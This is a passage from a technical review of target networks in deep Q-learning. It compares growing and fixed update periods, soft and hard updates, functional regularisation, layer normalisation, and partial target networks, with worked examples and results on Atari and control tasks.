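They compare the number of samples needed to reach an expected error of ε. Let ξ be the smallest probability with which the agent tries any state-action pair. The best fixed period needs on the order of

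log(1/((1 − γ)ε)) / (ξ²(1 − γ)⁵ε²)

samples when γ is close to 1, and the growing schedule removes the logarithm. At γ = 0.99 that logarithm rises from 4.6 to 9.2 as ε falls from 1 to 0.01, so the advantage is real but modest.

They call fixed periods provably suboptimal, but their proof applies to an upper bound on the error, and the true error could behave differently. The bound is also loose. In their test problem, with 52 state-action pairs and γ = 0.7, the analysis requires every period to be at least 1.65 million updates long, yet the experiments used periods starting at 1,000.

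### Tests of the growing schedule

That test problem is a 4 × 4 grid with a region of very noisy rewards, −2.1 or 2.0 with equal probability. The agent can easily overestimate the value of entering the region, although the average reward there is negative. At γ = 0.9, the error levelled off at a high value with fixed update periods of 1,000 and 10,000, and fell to about 0.1 only with a period of 100,000. The growing schedule reached the lowest final errors. At γ = 0.95 it still left a substantial error if it started from 1,000, so the starting period still needs some tuning.

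The grid results overstate how much a table needs target freezing. The step size is 1 at the start of each period and falls only within the period, so a run with m = 1 uses a step size of 1 at every update and never averages anything. The comparison omits ordinary Q-learning with a step size that keeps shrinking, which also converges in a table. The experiment supports a growing period over a fixed one under this step-size rule.

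Weissmann and colleagues also sketch a rule that copies the weights when the regression is accurate enough, instead of after a set number of updates. It tracks the average error of each table entry and copies the weights once the mean size of these averages falls below 1/n², where n counts the copies. On the grid, this beat a fixed period of a million updates by stopping unnecessary regressions early. The rule would need a different accuracy measure for a network, which has no separate entries to track.

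### From tables to networks

The argument for growing periods only partly carries over to networks. Early targets are still too poor to be worth fitting precisely, and later ones still benefit from more averaging. But the recursion assumes that a backup followed by an accurate fit always shrinks the error. With shared weights, a period can be too short for stability, and on some problems lengthening it causes divergence. Averaging also can't remove the part of the fitting error that comes from the network's limits and the finite data.

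The evidence for the growing schedule with neural networks comes from one small task, Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing. Weissmann and colleagues ran DQN with plain gradient descent instead of Adam and lowered the step size from 0.01 to 0.0001 within each period. The growing schedule helped when the initial period was short and did no harm when it was long. On a 12.5-million-step Atari run that started with a period of 10,000 steps, the rule with γ = 0.99 would update the target about 334 times and finish with a period of about 94,000 steps. That is a much larger change than their experiment tested.

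Sweeps of fixed periods suggest that the best setting varies by task and that there is often a wide range of acceptable values:

- Lee, Park and Lee (2025), in *Deep Q-Learning with Gradient Target Tracking*, tried periods of 1, 10, 100, 200 and 500 on CartPole and found 10 best. Their roughly tuned periods for two other small tasks were 50 for Acrobot and 500 for Pendulum.
- On four MinAtar games, Pleiss and colleagues measured the area under DQN's normalised learning curve, where 1 would mean peak performance from the start. It was 0.305 with a period of 100 steps, 0.292 with the default of 1,000, and 0.226 with 10,000.
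- On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, Tian and colleagues found T-SAC largely stable for periods from 20 to 10,000 updates, with slightly slower learning at the longest.

In the MinAtar sweep, an update period ten times longer than the default performed far worse than one ten times shorter, which did slightly better than the default. The tuned values for the small control tasks differ 50-fold, though, so a setting taken from another task can be badly wrong.

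### Hard against soft updates

Tian and colleagues compared the two kinds of update within one agent. They report that hard copies matched or exceeded soft updates on locomotion tasks and on a box-pushing task with sparse rewards. This is limited evidence about which kind of update is better, because their hard target is about ten updates old on average, against 200 for a soft target at SAC's usual rate. The advantage could therefore come from using more recent targets rather than from copying all at once. A fair test would tune m and τ separately, or at least compare settings that spread values equally fast.

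Theory doesn't favour either in general. Soft updates avoided the overshoot in the sign-reversed example, but both types stabilised the example with overlapping features.

### Training on transitions whose targets are still fresh

Target-aligned learning is meant to keep a slowly updated target network while avoiding its most outdated values. Pleiss and colleagues draw twice as many transitions as they need, compute each one's target with both the target network and the online network, and train on the half where the two agree best. The training targets still come from the target network.

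Suppose the current estimate is 5 and the target network gives a target of 8, so the step is 3. If the online network gives a target of 9, the full step does not go past it, and the transition scores 1. If the online network gives 7, the full step goes past it by 1. The score is then the online error, 2, divided by the sum of that error and the gap between the two targets, which gives 2/(2 + 1) = 0.67. If the online network gives 4, the two targets lie on opposite sides of the estimate, and the same formula gives 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2.

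They tested the method on Atari-10, a set of ten games chosen to predict the median score over the full 57-game benchmark. Adding it to Double DQN raised the peak score in eight of the ten games, with a median gain of 38.18%. The 95% confidence interval across games runs from 3.64% to 98.69%, and each game had only one training run per method. The area under the learning curve is stronger evidence because it rose in all ten games, from 0.174 to 0.323 on average. Training took about 3% longer. Doubling the batch size, which uses as many forward passes, did not help on Atari.

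With SAC, the method increased area by an average of 10% over six control tasks and five seeds, and training took 18% longer. It also made the length of the update period matter less. On MinAtar, a tenfold longer period reduced DQN's area by 22.6% but reduced the target-aligned version's by only 2.1%.

Pleiss and colleagues attribute the gains to fresher targets, but that is probably only part of the explanation. When the target network was updated every 100 steps, so that targets were never very old, their method still beat DQN by 40%, although the shorter period alone had improved DQN by less than 5%. Selection also changes which data the network is trained on. A transition that ends an episode has the same target under both networks, so it gets the top score, and its target is exact because it contains no bootstrapped estimate. The experiments don't separate this effect from freshness.

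The selection can also bias the estimates, as Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. If an action leads at random to one of two next states and only one of them has a changing value, the method tends to drop transitions into the state whose value is changing, which shifts the average target towards that of the other state.

### Learning the target by gradient descent

Lee and colleagues train the target network instead of copying the online network's weights into it. In their asymmetric method, the target network takes gradient steps to reduce β times the squared difference between its predictions and the online network's on the same minibatch. In their symmetric method, each network bootstraps from the other, and both losses include a penalty for disagreement between the networks.

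Lee and colleagues prove that both methods converge to the optimal values when those values are stored in a table. In that case, the asymmetric update is a soft update of the visited entry with rate αβ, so it replaces one setting, m or τ, with another, β. They found performance less sensitive to β, which they varied from 0.01 to 100 on CartPole. Overall performance was similar. DQN with a period of 10 learned slightly better on CartPole, the methods were comparable on Acrobot, and both new methods beat DQN on Pendulum. The new methods often learned faster at first and then collapsed, and Lee and colleagues suspect this happens because the target's gradient steps overshoot.

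The linear analysis suggests a further reason for caution. A soft update moves all the target weights at the same rate, but with a linear value function the asymmetric method moves them by αβΣ(θ − θ⁻) on average. The target then follows the online weights slowly in the very directions where the online network learns slowly. When β is small, the online weights settle near the regression solution Fe⁻, and the target error follows

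e⁻ ← [I − αβ(Σ − γC)]e⁻

This is TD learning with step size αβ, so slowing the target in this way brings back the instability that the target network is meant to remove. In the example with features (1, 0) and (2, 1), the average updates diverge for every positive α and β if both networks update from the same old weights. Ordinary hard and soft updates can stabilise that example.

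## Can something else do the work of a target network?

The update with a target network equals the ordinary TD update plus one extra term, which is the slow copy's contribution. Researchers have since tried to reproduce that term's effect by other means, and some of their methods need no second network.

### A target network as a hidden penalty

For one transition, a target network moves the online weights in the direction

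[r + γQ(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

where a′ is the next action whose value enters the target. Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, add and subtract the online network's estimate of the same next action, which gives

[r + γQ(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ)] ∇Q(s, a; θ) − γ[Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The first part is the TD update without a target network. The second part is zero just after a copy and grows as the online network moves away from its old estimates. If the online estimate of the next action has risen from 8 to 9 since the last copy, then at γ = 0.9 the target in the first part is 0.9 higher, and the second part subtracts that 0.9.

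The hidden term, which Piché and colleagues call an implicit regulariser, measures how much the estimate at (s′, a′) has changed and corrects the estimate at (s, a). It resembles a penalty for changing the estimates, but a real penalty would measure and correct the same state-action pair. For a linear value function, the term's average is −γC(θ − θ⁻), which is the gradient of a penalty only if C is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

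In the example with features 1 and −2 and γ = 0.75, γC is −1.5, so the term pushes the online weight away from the target weight, more strongly the further apart they are. This is the overshoot that made learning diverge at periods of 16 and above. In the original one-weight example, γC is 1.8 and the term pulls the weight back, but only enough to slow the growth.

Piché and colleagues also object that the strength of the pull is γ, which belongs to the problem and isn't free for tuning.

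### Making the penalty explicit

Their alternative bootstraps from the online network and adds a penalty with its own strength κ:

½[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′; θ) − Q(s, a; θ)]² + (κ/2)[Q(s, a; θ) − Q(s, a; θ⁻)]²

As in DQN, the gradient treats the target as a constant. The old weights θ⁻ now appear only in the penalty, so the method still stores a second network but computes its targets with the current weights.

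For a linear value function and a fixed policy, Piché and colleagues prove that if TD learning converges, the penalised version also converges for small enough κ and long enough periods. The proof has two steps. With a small κ, the updates between two copies differ little from TD learning, so they settle too. The point where they settle then carries over only a fraction of the old error, and that fraction shrinks to zero with κ. A target network has no such guarantee, as the sign-reversed example shows. There, with κ = 0.75 and α = 0.1, the penalised update multiplies the error at each copy by

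0.23 + 0.77 × 0.675ᵐ

which is 0.75 at m = 1 and falls towards 0.23, so no period causes divergence.

The penalty can work in more cases than this result covers. When the period is long, an eigenvalue f of the fitted Q-iteration matrix F becomes κ/(1 + κ − f). This is below 1 in absolute value whenever the real part of f is below 1, and a large enough κ also makes the updates between copies converge if the step size is small. For a fixed policy, the penalty can therefore stabilise every linear problem that a long-period target network can, including some where TD learning diverges. In the example with features (1, 0) and (2, 1), with κ = 0.75 and α = 0.1, the penalty converges when the period is at least 11 updates, compared with at least 10 for a target network.

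Piché and colleagues consider it unlikely that a target network will stabilise an unstable TD learner, and they prove that it never does with a single feature and long periods. But it can with two features, and it also does on Baird's star. In an earlier version of their paper, they note that for small κ, neither functional regularisation's region of convergence nor the target network's contains the other in general. Neither method helps when F has a real eigenvalue above 1. In the one-weight example with κ = 1 and long periods, functional regularisation multiplies the weight by almost 5 at each copy, compared with 1.8 for a target network.

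The experiments favour the explicit penalty, especially with off-policy data. Piché and colleagues trained a neural network in a small four-room gridworld and compared its estimates with the exact values. The two methods performed about equally when the agent acted almost greedily, but the target network did much worse than the penalty when at least half the agent's actions were random. With 95% random actions, lengthening the target period did not help the target network, while the penalised agent kept improving up to a period of 500. However, the penalised agent had an extra setting to tune, which gave it more chances to find a good configuration.

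After tuning κ, they replaced the target network in three Atari agents and tested them with ten new random seeds per game. The third agent, Rainbow, combines Double DQN with several other improvements, including multi-step returns and prioritised replay. The table gives the change in final score.

| Game | DQN | Double DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | +9% | −5% | +18% |
| Breakout | +6% | +24% | −7% |
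| Enduro | +24% | +70% | 0% |
| Qbert | +38% | +7% | +2% |
| Seaquest | +42% | −33% | +21% |
| Space Invaders | +9% | +34% | +73% |

The gain is consistent for DQN and less so for the stronger agents. Rainbow's Seaquest result is mostly noise, since its standard error is more than half the score. The penalised agents bootstrap from current weights, so the DQN column is good evidence that targets don't have to come from old weights, though something still has to limit how fast the estimates change.

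### Staying close to the previous answer

Asadi, Fakoor and colleagues (2021), in *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network*, describe the target network as the previous iterate of a proximal-point method. Such a method solves a sequence of problems, each with a penalty for moving far from the last solution. DQN solves a sequence of regressions without this penalty, so they add it. At every update, the online weights also move a small fraction α/c̃ of the way back towards the target weights, where a larger c̃ means a weaker penalty. With their settings, α = 0.0001 and c̃ = 0.2, the fraction is 0.0005.

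DQN Pro still takes its targets from the target network, and its penalty acts on the weights. With a penalty of strength η, the long-period factor in the sign-reversed example is (η − 1.5)/(η + 1). This is above −1 once η exceeds 0.25, so the penalty keeps the overshoot from growing. In the one-weight example the factor is (η + 1.8)/(η + 1), which is above 1 for every η, so the penalty can't fix that failure.

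Asadi and colleagues prove that a Bellman backup with a penalty of this kind, applied to a table of values, still converges to the optimal values. Their proof requires the looseness c to be above 2/(1 − γ), which is 200 at γ = 0.99. The ordinary squared distance does not need this restriction, because the penalised backup is then a weighted average, with weight c/(c + 1) on the full backup and 1/(c + 1) on the old values. Fu and colleagues tested this damping. It also shrinks any noise in the backup, and in a small gridworld with artificial noise, the best amount of damping rose with the noise level.

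On 55 Atari games with five seeds each, DQN Pro and a Rainbow version both beat the original agents. To check whether a poor target period explained DQN's worse results, Asadi and colleagues tried four periods from 2,000 to 12,000 and three soft-update rates. DQN Pro beat all of them. Lowering the step size within each period closed only part of the gap in the four games they tested.

They report that, in their experience, penalising changes in the weights worked far better than penalising changes in the values. Piché and colleagues argue for penalising changes in the values, because the network's outputs are what matter and very different weights can produce the same outputs. The two groups changed different agents in different ways, so their scores don't show which penalty is better.

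Asadi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Learning the Target Network in Function Space* that copying the online network forces the two networks to have equal weights, although learning a single value function requires only equal outputs. Their method, Lookahead-Replicate, replaces the copy with training. After every 2,000 updates of the online network, it trains the target network for about 200 steps to reproduce the online network's outputs on states from the replay memory.

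Their convergence theorem does not cover the case that motivates the method. It assumes that the regression loss is strongly convex, so only one setting of the weights can fit a given set of targets. At a solution, both networks represent the same value function and fit the same targets, so their weights must be equal. For a linear value function, the theorem's conditions can't hold, because they require the smallest curvature of the loss to be more than 3.5 times its largest.

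The experiments are more convincing. Lookahead-Replicate beat Rainbow on 55 Atari games with five seeds. It also won when both agents took the same number of gradient steps, which gave Rainbow about 9% more data. An intermediate number of target-network steps worked best. The weights of the two networks had clearly different magnitudes during training, so a target network can help without being an older version of the online network, as long as it gives similar values and stays fixed between updates.

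### Softening the max or normalising the batch

The methods so far all keep a second network. DeepMellow, which Kim, Asadi and colleagues introduced in 2019, was an early attempt to remove it. It replaces the max in the target with the mellowmax operator, which for n action values is

(1/ω) log[(1/n) Σₐ exp(ω Q(s′, a))]

The result approaches the max as ω grows and the plain average as ω falls to zero. For estimates of 5 and 8, ω = 1 gives 7.36. Softening the max reduces overestimation because an estimate that is too high by chance has less effect on the result.

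Mellowmax cannot break the loop in the two-state examples because they have only one action. Its effect can also be tiny. With n actions, mellowmax is at most log(n)/ω below the max, so with four actions and the DeepMellow setting for Breakout, ω = 1,000, the difference is at most 0.0014. *Bridging the performance-gap between target-free and target-based reinforcement learning* (Vincent, Tripathi and colleagues, 2025) tested mellowmax on Breakout and Seaquest and found that agents still did better with a target network. It also cites a 2021 follow-up by other researchers in which adding the target network back helped.

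CrossQ, by Bhatt and colleagues, removes the target network from soft actor-critic. It relies on batch normalisation, which rescales each hidden unit by its mean and spread over the current minibatch. Minibatches of past actions and of next actions chosen by the current policy have different statistics, so CrossQ computes the statistics from a mixture of the two. It also uses bounded activations, two critics to reduce overestimation, and a variant of batch normalisation with running averages. Tian and colleagues describe it as the strongest result among methods without a target network, with state-of-the-art sample efficiency in continuous control.

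This success has not carried over well to other settings. Vincent and colleagues found that batch normalisation lowered Atari scores, and they cite 2025 work in which restoring the target network improved CrossQ. CrossQ makes so many changes at once that it is hard to say how much of its stability comes from normalisation.

### PQN: layer normalisation and fresh data

*Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) introduces PQN, an agent with neither a target network nor a large replay memory. PQN plays many copies of the environment in parallel and trains on the experience it has just collected. Its network uses layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a layer's activations for each input and divides by their standard deviation. Unlike batch normalisation, it uses no statistics from other inputs.

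PQN beat PPO, a widely used policy-learning method, on a ten-game Atari suite after training for about one hour instead of 2.5. It also beat Double DQN with the same number of frames and 780,000 gradient updates instead of 12.5 million. On the full 57 games, it needed 100 million more frames than Rainbow to reach the same median score, but roughly one fiftieth of the computing time. In Craftax, an open-ended survival game, it scored 16% of the maximum, compared with 15.3% for PPO.

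These scores do not measure what the target network was worth, because PQN changes several things that affect stability:

- Its data come from the current policy, so they are less off-policy than a replay memory.
- It trains on λ-returns, which average returns of different lengths. The best setting, λ = 0.65, beat one-step targets by a wide margin. It puts a total weight of about 0.97 on bootstrapped estimates, similar to a three-step return.
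- Layer normalisation raised its Atari scores significantly, and batch normalisation throughout the network could lower them.

Adding a replay memory of a million transitions to PQN did not change its final score but made training take about six times as long. This suggests that PQN does not need fresh data to be stable. The main ablations do not include a version with a target network, so they do not show whether one would still help.

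### How layer normalisation can limit divergence

Gallici and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem for TD learning with layer normalisation and a ridge penalty, without a target network and with off-policy data allowed. The network has one hidden layer of k units, normalised so that the hidden vector has length at most 1, and a final layer of weights.

1. Let J be the Jacobian of the average update, which is −(Σ − γC) for a linear value function. If vᵀJv is negative for every direction v and every setting of the weights, each sufficiently small average step moves the weights closer to the solution.
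2. The quantity vᵀJv has two parts. Suppose that a small move along v changes the current estimate at the rate g and the next estimate at the rate g′. The off-policy part is then the average of γg′g − g². The other part comes from the curvature of the network.
3. For any g, γg′g − g² is at most γ²g′²/4, with equality at g = γg′/2. Only the next estimate's sensitivity g′ is left to control.
4. For moves in the final weights, g′ depends on the hidden vector of the next state. Normalisation keeps that vector's length at 1 or less, so for directions of length 1 the off-policy part is at most (γL/2)², where L is the steepest slope of the activation after normalisation. This bound holds for every transition, so the data distribution no longer matters.
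5. Moves in the hidden weights add a term that shrinks like 1/k, and the curvature part shrinks like 1/√k. A wide enough network makes both negligible.
6. A ridge penalty slightly stronger than (γL/2)² on the final weights, with a small one on the hidden weights, cancels what is left and makes vᵀJv negative.

Step 4 matters most. With unnormalised features, g′ can be arbitrarily large, which is how off-policy data cause divergence. In the one-weight example, the next state's feature was twice as long as the current state's. If both feature vectors have the same length, training on one transition cannot move the next state's estimate further than the current state's, and discounting makes the target move even less.

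Several transitions together can still create the loop. If a normalised layer produced the input vectors from the version of Baird's star in which all seven have length 1, equal errors in the six outer states would move the central estimate 1.29 times as far as the outer estimates. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the estimates would double about every 65 updates. Layer normalisation alone therefore does not rule out divergence, which is why the theorem needs the penalty.

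The proof needs a large penalty, above 0.245 at γ = 0.99 and L = 1, whereas about 0.107 is enough in this star example. The eigenvalues of the hidden layer's feature covariance matrix add up to at most 1, so at most four of them can exceed 0.245, however wide the layer is. In every other direction, the penalty shrinks the regression solution by more than half. The linear proofs with a ridge penalty have the same weakness, and Gallici and colleagues recommend using such penalties sparingly. Except on Baird's star, all their agents were stable without one, so the theorem does not cover the agent that produced the scores.

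The proof's setting differs from PQN in other ways. The theorem covers evaluation of a fixed policy, so it omits the max, and it assumes data from a fixed distribution, while PQN's policy keeps changing. It also requires the weights to stay in a bounded set, the step size to shrink, and the activation functions to be smooth, which excludes the common max(0, z). The theorem doesn't give a bound on how wide the network must be.

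Learning converged on Baird's star when Gallici and colleagues combined normalisation with a small penalty. Most of the effect came from normalisation, and the penalty alone made little difference. This is stronger evidence for the proof's account of normalisation than for the size of the penalty in the proof.

### Learning from a stream

Stream Q(λ), which Elsayed, Vasan and Mahmood introduced in 2024, goes further than PQN by learning from each transition once, as it arrives, with no replay memory, minibatches, parallel environments or target network. In their place, it uses layer normalisation, as PQN does. It also normalises its observations and rewards, starts with 90% of its weights at zero, and uses an optimiser that adapts the step size to keep a single update from overshooting. Returns with λ = 0.8 lower the weight on bootstrapped estimates to about 0.95.

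Almost every one of these changes acts against some cause of instability, so the agent shows that a target network isn't necessary, but not which change removed the need for it. The agent may also still benefit from a partial target network. Vincent and colleagues added one to Stream Q(λ) on seven Atari games. A frozen copy of the last layer alone made no difference, but a version with three trained heads learned more than 10% faster.

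### Freezing only the last layer

The main contribution of Vincent and colleagues is a partial target network. They keep a single network and store an old copy of only its last linear layer. To compute a target, they pass the next state through the current hidden layers and then through the old copy of the last layer. The extra memory is negligible because almost all weights are in the hidden layers.

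An extension of this method gives the network a chain of output layers, or heads. Head 0 stays frozen, head 1 learns a Bellman backup of head 0, head 2 learns a backup of head 1, and so on up to head K. After each target period, every head except the last copies the weights of the next one. The network thus learns K successive backups at once, whereas DQN learns one at a time.

They measured the area under the learning curve relative to the same agent with a full target network, with five seeds per Atari game:

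| Setting | No target network | Frozen last layer, K = 1 | Best K reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 games, no layer normalisation | −60% | −18% | −15% (K = 3) |
| 15 games, layer normalisation | −10% | smaller gap | +6% (K = 9) |
| 10 games, larger network, layer normalisation | −8% | smaller gap | about 0% |
| 10 games, fixed data set, larger network, layer normalisation | −26% | – | −6% (K = 9) |

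On hard continuous-control tasks, freezing the last layer recovered the performance the agent lost without a target network, with 49% fewer weights in total. In the word game Wordle, a language model with K = 9 beat the version with a full target network by more than 5% and used 88 million fewer weights than that version's 264 million. Outside Wordle, the method saves memory but not computing time.

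K = 1 gives the cleanest test of the mechanism, since larger values of K also change how much the network learns from each transition. With a linear value function, freezing the last layer would be the same as using a full target network, because the features never change. In a deep network with a frozen last layer, the targets can move only when the hidden layers change. Without layer normalisation, this version recovered 70% of the loss, which suggests that much of the harmful feedback runs through the last layer. Vincent and colleagues also found that each update changed the targets less with the frozen layer than without any target network.

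Layer normalisation made even more difference. With it, removing the target network lowered performance by 10% instead of 60%. This fits the account in which instability comes from updates that raise their own targets, because normalisation limits how far they can do so. A general need for fixed regression targets would not explain the smaller drop in performance, since the targets still move at every step. But layer normalisation also improved the agents that had a target network, so it does more than limit this feedback. Vincent and colleagues also cite ablations of two large agents, from 2023 and 2024, in which the target network remained important for getting the benefit of a bigger network.

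The results from the fixed data set also support this. An agent that cannot collect new experience cannot correct the values of actions it overrates, so the loop should be stronger and the target network more useful. Removing the target network lowered performance by 26% with the fixed data set and by 8% in online training, with the same kind of network on nearly the same games. The offline agent also used a different loss function, which may account for part of the difference.
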